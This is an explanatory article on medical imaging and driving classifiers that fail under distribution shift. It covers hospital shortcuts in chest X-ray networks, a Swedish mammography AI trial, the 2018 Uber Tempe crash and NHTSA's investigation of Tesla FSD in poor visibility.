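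*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes chest drains as a typical shortcut in detecting pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a drain, so many X-rays of the condition also show one. A network that only detects drains could do well on a hospital's archive and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. External validation might not reveal the problem, because other hospitals use drains too.

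### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same type of CNN on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. The table gives the AUC of each network on new images.

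| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Most of that drop arises because the two hospitals' different pneumonia rates raised the pooled AUC. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

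The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. The published figures imply that the network ranked almost all of these pairs correctly. Within a single hospital, its AUC was only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other, so it did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

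A better way to measure how much performance a network loses at a new hospital is to compare it with a locally trained network on the same images. At Mount Sinai, the NIH network had an AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.802 for the local network. At the NIH, the Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.750 for the local network. The Indiana results are too imprecise to add much, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

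Zech and colleagues also trained a CNN to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but hiding it would probably not have been enough. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were sufficient to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. (Each region's score also depends on nearby pixels, so the marker may have affected several regions.)

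Another CNN distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network trained and used at a single hospital can also learn shortcuts. Boosted trees can learn shortcuts too, but a developer can delete a suspicious column from a table much more easily than remove a pattern spread across an image.

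These results show that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia networks used this information. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues created training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled internal test and 0.732 on patients from Indiana, which was not in the training data. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

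### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources also separated the two classes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this method with 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and negative X-rays from the NIH.

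The resulting networks lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, whose positive and negative examples came from the same region, also did much worse on outside data. Simpler models had the same problem.

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The maps often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then edited the images to test whether these features mattered. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image, as if the patient had been positioned differently, also raised the odds.

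Some of these shortcuts also work on outside data. For example, patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish collections. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease. The exact share is unknown because they did not measure how much of the performance in Spain came from shortcuts.

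### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so the training data alone doesn't determine which shortcuts a network learns. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models a developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that determines details such as the network's starting weights.

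D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to classify everyday photographs, changing only the random seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

They then trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions' AUCs varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on 3,712 ordinary test images (p = 0.007). Two versions had similar calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. With a fixed referral threshold, those two could send different numbers of patients to a specialist, even though the standard test gave no reason to prefer either.

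The evidence from a network for skin conditions is weaker. The accuracy of ten versions varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the variation in three of the four types tested. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03, which is not strong evidence after four tests, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

A hospital that validates one version of a network has therefore not validated the next, even if the developer retrains it on the same images. Developers can reduce the risk by training several versions and comparing them on images from a new camera or hospital.

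### Chest X-ray networks in 2026

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a CNN and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on NIH chest X-rays. They tested both on images from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. The CNN's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings they could compare at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings in Hanoi. The rise may be because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. The transformer's results were similar.

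The thresholds transferred much worse than the rankings. The CNN detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% (one of 121 cases) at Stanford. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. It still ranked patients well for both conditions, with AUCs above 0.82.

Edema was about eight times as common in the Stanford images, but a difference in prevalence alone does not change sensitivity, so the images or the definition of edema must also have differed. The Stanford radiologists may have labelled milder cases that the NIH reports would not have mentioned.

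Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could warn of errors, by measuring how strongly each map's highlighted areas were concentrated on the chest. At the NIH, this measure did no better than chance at separating the CNN's correct alerts from its false ones, with an AUC of 0.48. The distance between the CNN's score and the threshold did better, at 0.65, and combining the two did not meaningfully improve results at any hospital. The measure is crude, since a map that highlights the wrong part of a lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. But when the researchers compared the maps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings, the strongest point on the CNN's map was inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

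DeGrave and colleagues had called explanation methods such as saliency maps a prerequisite for clinical use. The two studies are compatible. A researcher can use the maps to find a fault that affects thousands of images and then confirm it by editing some of them, but a radiologist looking at one patient's map has no similar way to check it.

The loss of performance also depends on the type of scan. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that changing scanners reduced performance in 11 of 14 comparisons, with the largest losses for MRI and the smallest for CT. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, lists mostly small losses. For example, the AUC of a chest CT classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on outside data, and that of a prostate MRI system fell from 0.95 to 0.91. The review includes only six studies,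 and developers may be less likely to publish a failed external test.

### Tissue slides, stains and scanners

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with dyes and examine them under a microscope. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan the tissue. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested networks that find dividing cells in breast tumours. Their average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when they came from different scanners.

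Many newer systems use a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of tissue images. It converts each small patch of tissue into a list of numbers, which developers use to train a classifier for a particular disease. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centres.

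They compared each patch with the 50 patches whose numbers were most similar to its own. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. If 30 neighbours share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. The numbers from another model, Phikon-v2, were enough to identify a patch's centre with 99% accuracy but its cancer type with only 83%.

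Information about the centre is harmless if a classifier ignores it. To see whether it caused errors, de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours and examined the mistakes. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. This method probably exaggerates the problem because it gives every difference between patches a fixed weight. A trained classifier can learn to give less weight to features that vary between centres, provided its training data include several centres with similar mixes of disease.

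Trained classifiers can still make such errors. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 models on tissue from 34 centres and found robustness problems in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, one classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

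Scanning the same slides on several devices separates the effect of the scanner from differences between patients. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) did this with 384 breast cancer slides, five scanners and 14 models in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. According to the summary in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), AUCs stayed largely stable but the predicted probabilities shifted. A fixed threshold would therefore detect a different share of cases on each scanner. The chest X-ray networks had the same problem with edema. Shifted probabilities may also explain part of the drop in F1 score that Aubreville found, because F1 depends on a threshold.

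*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) tested 306 models under simulated changes in staining. The AUC varied by 0.007 to 0.079, depending on the model. Models that were more accurate on ordinary slides were only slightly more stable.

### A randomized trial of mammography screening

All these studies test classifiers on their own, but most hospitals would use them alongside doctors. The largest randomized trial of AI in cancer screening tested such a combination. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its results for about 106,000 Swedish women who had mammograms in 2021 and 2022. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. For the other half, software called Transpara,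 which uses a CNN, first gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read it, or two if the score was 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made the decisions.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
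| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). In an earlier interim analysis, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the AI.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Some are cancers that radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that the AI saved a lot of reading time without a large increase in missed cancers.

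The gain in sensitivity is also harder to interpret because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. With 93 interval cancers, as in the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78%. Most of the gain therefore came from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the AI led to an earlier diagnosis, but others might never have caused harm.

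*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the AI mainly found cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer new cancers in the next round.

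Testing the software alone could not have answered the trial's main question, because the result also depends on the radiologists, who may dismiss a correct mark, accept a wrong one or read less carefully when the score is low. The trial included these effects, and its randomly chosen comparison group was screened during the same months. The San Diego study of COMPOSER lacked such a group. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks, and it does not directly measure the classifier's robustness. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, some of the software's errors may have had no effect on the women.

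### Screening outside Sweden

The trial took place at four Swedish sites and used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also mentions that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The results are most relevant to European programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The European position paper cites two non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, so the gain in detection is probably not limited to Sweden.

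Even a software update can change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rules, the share of these cancers seen by only one reader would fall from about one in eight to one in fifteen.

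A British study shows what can happen when a programme adopts an AI system with a threshold based on old data. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women from five screening services. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower. Both sensitivities are lower than the Swedish ones, mainly because the British study counted cancers found up to 39 months later, including those found at the next screening.

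The researchers then ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. They had set the threshold with data from 2016, but the new mammograms were from 2023. At one service, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other, 12.3% compared with 5.3%. The AUC was still 0.98, so the system ranked the women as well as before. Newer equipment may partly explain the higher recall rates, because in the older records the rate was 10.9% on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% on its older one.

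### How much the remedies help

Training on data from more hospitals can help but can also introduce shortcuts. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, though the uncertainty was large. But in their experiment with artificial pneumonia rates, training on two hospitals with very different rates made the network worse in Indiana. Developers should therefore try to keep disease rates similar across the hospitals in the training data.

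Synthetic images can also add variety to the training data. In one study in the 2025 radiology review, they raised a multiple sclerosis network's AUC on external data from 0.836 to 0.933. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that adding a few tissue slides with different staining to the training data made classifiers of soft-tissue tumours more robust.

Developers can also retrain a foundation model to ignore differences between laboratories. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) did this with ten models and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87, on a newer version of the index with a maximum of 1. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found gains of 0.048 to 0.366, with most models levelling off at about 0.9. These are large improvements, but the index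 measures similarities between images, not how many wrong diagnoses the retraining would prevent. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites tests of corrections without retraining, in which standardising the colours and adjusting the model's output for each centre still left some loss of performance at other hospitals.

Resetting the threshold with local data takes much less work. In London, Kelly and colleagues reset it after about two weeks, and the recall rate fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at one service and from 12.3% to 10% at the other. Both rates were still above those of the human readers. A new threshold would probably also help with edema at Stanford, where the network ranked patients well, but it can't fix a network that ranks patients by which hospital they attended or whether they have a chest drain.

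Discarding the least confident alerts has a similar effect to raising the threshold. In Hanoi, Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of the CNN's alerts that scored furthest above the threshold, and the share of alerts that were false fell from 57% to 42%. By these figures, the hospital would avoid about 410 of 657 false alerts but lose about 170 of 503 correct ones.

Monitoring in London revealed an unexpectedly high recall rate within two weeks, but a loss of sensitivity would take much longer to notice. The 9,266 women in that part of the study had only 73 cancers detected at screening. If the system's sensitivity for such cancers fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about seven more, which is hard to distinguish from chance. After a software update, a hospital can run the new version on old mammograms with known outcomes. A new scanner has no such mammograms, and it can take years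 to learn which of the women it examined had a cancer that screening missed.

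## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian whose classification kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Self-driving software has to classify the same object repeatedly as it moves, and it uses the labels to predict where the object will go. A mammography network, by contrast, classifies each image once, and a radiologist can look at the image again before anyone acts on the result.

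The main account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from data the car had recorded.

### From a label to a predicted path

The car was a Volvo XC90 with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, Uber's software combined these sensors to label each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and from a goal that depended on the label:

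- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along that lane.
- An "other" object got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

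Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. The table shows the resulting predictions for Herzberg, who was walking from the car's left to its right.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
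| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The lane widths in the NTSB report imply that Herzberg walked about 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds before impact, at a fairly steady pace. At 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 7 feet to the left of the car's lane, and projecting her path from her earlier movement would have put her in front of the car. But the label had just changed to "bicycle", so the software had no earlier positions to project from. The car was then about 160 feet away and could have stopped in about 140, even with the gentle braking that Uber allowed.

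About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, the direction she was walking. This plan made sense only for a stationary object, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

A more stable label might not have been enough for the software to predict her path correctly. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use a little tracking history, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Even with the correct label, the software would not have assigned her the goal of crossing. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have helped most, because they showed her moving sideways whatever the label was.

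The missing goal is hard to excuse as an oversight about a rare event. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The operators' training also included such crossings.

Path prediction can also fail for reasons other than classification. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis, reported that two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it. The pickup was at a persistent angle to the tow truck instead of directly behind it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, and the software wrongly predicted its motion.

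### Detected but not recognised

If a pedestrian goes undetected, as can happen in poor visibility, the planning software has nothing to react to, and the remedy is better sensors or a better detector. In Tempe, Herzberg became visible on the car's forward video about two seconds before impact, but the radar and lidar had detected her well before that. The case would have counted as a success in a test that measured only whether the software had detected her.

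Testing the labels could also miss the problem, because average accuracy does not depend on the order of the errors. Suppose software labels a pedestrian ten times a second for five seconds and gets 45 of the 50 labels right, an accuracy of 90%. If the five errors are consecutive, the label changes at most twice. If they are evenly spread, it changes about ten times, and software that discards the pedestrian's history at each change never has more than about a second of movement to work with. Developers therefore need to test classifiers on sequences as well as single images, and count how often the label changes.

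Labels can alternate when two scores are nearly equal. If the score for "vehicle" falls from 0.41 to 0.39 while the score for "other" stays at 0.40, the label changes even though the scores have barely moved. The NTSB's timeline gives only the labels, so it does not show whether this happened in Tempe. Averaging the scores over several readings makes labels more stable, but it also delays the response when an object's appearance really changes. A label change would have erased the object's history whether the classifier was a neural network or boosted trees.

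### Braking too late and too gently

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake then, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a crash would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator was supposed to take over in that time, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

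After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay may have mattered less than the limit on how quickly braking could build up. A simple calculation suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash under that limit, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s, which people are much more likely to survive.

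Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking. A company that suppresses emergency braking to avoid false alarms still needs another reliable way to stop the car.

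The Volvo had a factory system that warns the driver and brakes automatically for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

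Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which the factory system could respond to pedestrians. But when the British group Thatcham Research tested the standard car on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. So the factory system would probably have saved Herzberg or at least made the impact much less severe.

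### The operator and the company

The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

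The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Improving a classifier can therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining errors, unless the company also checks that they are paying attention.

Uber did little of this. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Those they did check had shown 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

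### The finding of probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and too little protection against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

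A commentary by Visual Expert objects that the contributing factors leave out the faults of the driving software. The formal statement of cause does omit them, but the NTSB's separate findings criticise Uber for failing to manage the risk that the software would misclassify a pedestrian and mispredict her path. The investigators expected errors from a system still in development and judged the company by the safeguards around it. This is a sensible way to assess a test programme with an operator on board. In a driverless car, no one would be there to correct the same errors, so an explanation of a crash should give the software's faults more weight.

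### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It made several changes to the software:

- An object now keeps its tracking history when its label changes.
- The software can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- The one-second delay is gone, and the car brakes hard even if it can only reduce the impact.
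- Volvo's warning and braking system stays on, because Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.

The company also put two people in each car again, added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a safety department.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking with more than four seconds left. This is encouraging but weak evidence of general improvement, because the engineers already knew about this case. The new version also included other changes, so it is unclear which of them made the difference. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

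### Avoiding an object without knowing what it is

Newer systems often include a check that doesn't need a specific label. Aurora, a driverless truck company, uses one. Its later hardware combined its own equipment with that of Uber's group, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes two layers of perception software. The first identifies and tracks familiar objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. The second, called the Remainder Explainer, checks whether sensor returns that the first layer cannot explain come from a physical obstacle. It then calculates an avoidance score from properties such as the obstacle's size, likely material and motion. Near El Paso, an Aurora truck steered around a charred trailer that partly blocked its lane, although the training data had contained nothing like it.

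Uber's software could also detect objects it could not identify, but it treated them as stationary. Aurora (2021) describes a system that tracks unknown moving objects and predicts their paths. In its example, a box falls from a pickup truck, and the software estimates where the box will go and stops the car. This ability would have been more useful in Tempe. Both accounts come from the company, and each gives a single example without rates of missed obstacles or false alarms.

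Zoox, another developer of driverless cars, runs a separate collision-avoidance system in parallel with its main software. According to a job notice for a *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the system combines geometric algorithms with deep learning to detect obstacles on the car's intended path. A system that reacts only to objects already in the car's path has little time to work. Herzberg entered the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when only hard braking could have helped. Volvo's simulation suggests that hard braking would usually have been enough.

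Researchers call this approach class-agnostic detection. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) defines it as finding objects by their intrinsic properties instead of predefined labels. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) explains that it is needed because ordinary detectors may miss an unfamiliar object or confidently mistake it for a familiar one. *DriveOSS* (2026) provides lidar data for testing detectors on unexpected obstacles such as backpacks and shopping carts. Good results on these obstacles would not show that a system could reliably track a person pushing a bicycle, because the person and the bicycle are each familiar and only the combination is unusual.

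Driving software still has to judge which detected objects matter, because a car that avoided all of them would brake for plastic bags and exhaust fumes. That judgment can be wrong. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*). According to The Robot Report, the software had given the pole a low damage score.

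Some hazards also require the car to do more than detect an obstacle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that its cars may drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because they fail to recognise the zones. A car can avoid a traffic cone without classifying it, but it has to recognise that a row of cones means the lane ahead is closed.

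## Cameras in glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation and corruption tests

The Uber car in Tempe had lidar, radar and cameras, and it detected Elaine Herzberg well before the impact. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust degrades its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

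### Investigation EA26002

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the case covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, which are all the Teslas in the United States with FSD, whether or not they have shown a fault. It includes nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

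The alleged defect is that FSD's "degradation detection system" fails to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras, and fails to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not concluded that this defect exists, but it reported that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

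The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

Nine crashes are too few, and too unevenly reported, to give a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla the data. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its federal crash reports, so outsiders can check little of this.

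On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for the miles driven each month in each driving mode but not for the miles driven in fog or glare, so even complete answers might not yield a crash rate for those conditions.

The answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including the details of each crash and the changes it has made to the system. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The investigation appears to have remained open, with no recall, as of early December 2026.

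### Detecting degraded cameras

A degradation detector is itself a classifier, which sorts moments of driving by whether visibility is good enough for the cameras. NHTSA has treated Tesla's detector as one. For two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asked for the threshold, the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust.

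Poor visibility is uncommon, so most alerts can be false, as in tests for a rare disease. If visibility is poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, a detector that catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the clear ones raises more than ten false alerts for each correct one. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more minutes of poor visibility.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Its reasons are not public, but one possible explanation is that the system produced too many false alerts. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers. It also asked which updates since April 2023 reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether missed detections rose as a result. NHTSA seems less worried about unnecessary braking. On the day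 it sent the letter, it closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

A correct alert can still come too late for the driver to stop. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, so a warning about a stationary vehicle has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it. In fog, the cameras may not detect the vehicle at that distance, so the system has to warn about the fog itself, before there is any obstacle to detect.

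The driver also has to believe the warning matters. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla started removing radar from its cars in 2021. Musk's main argument is that extra sensors can contradict the cameras. Futurism reports that in August 2025 he argued that uncertainty over which sensor to trust when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras makes driving more dangerous. The argument has some merit, because ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but direction poorly, so a bridge over the road can register as an obstacle on it. Cameras are also cheap, and people drive using mainly their eyes.

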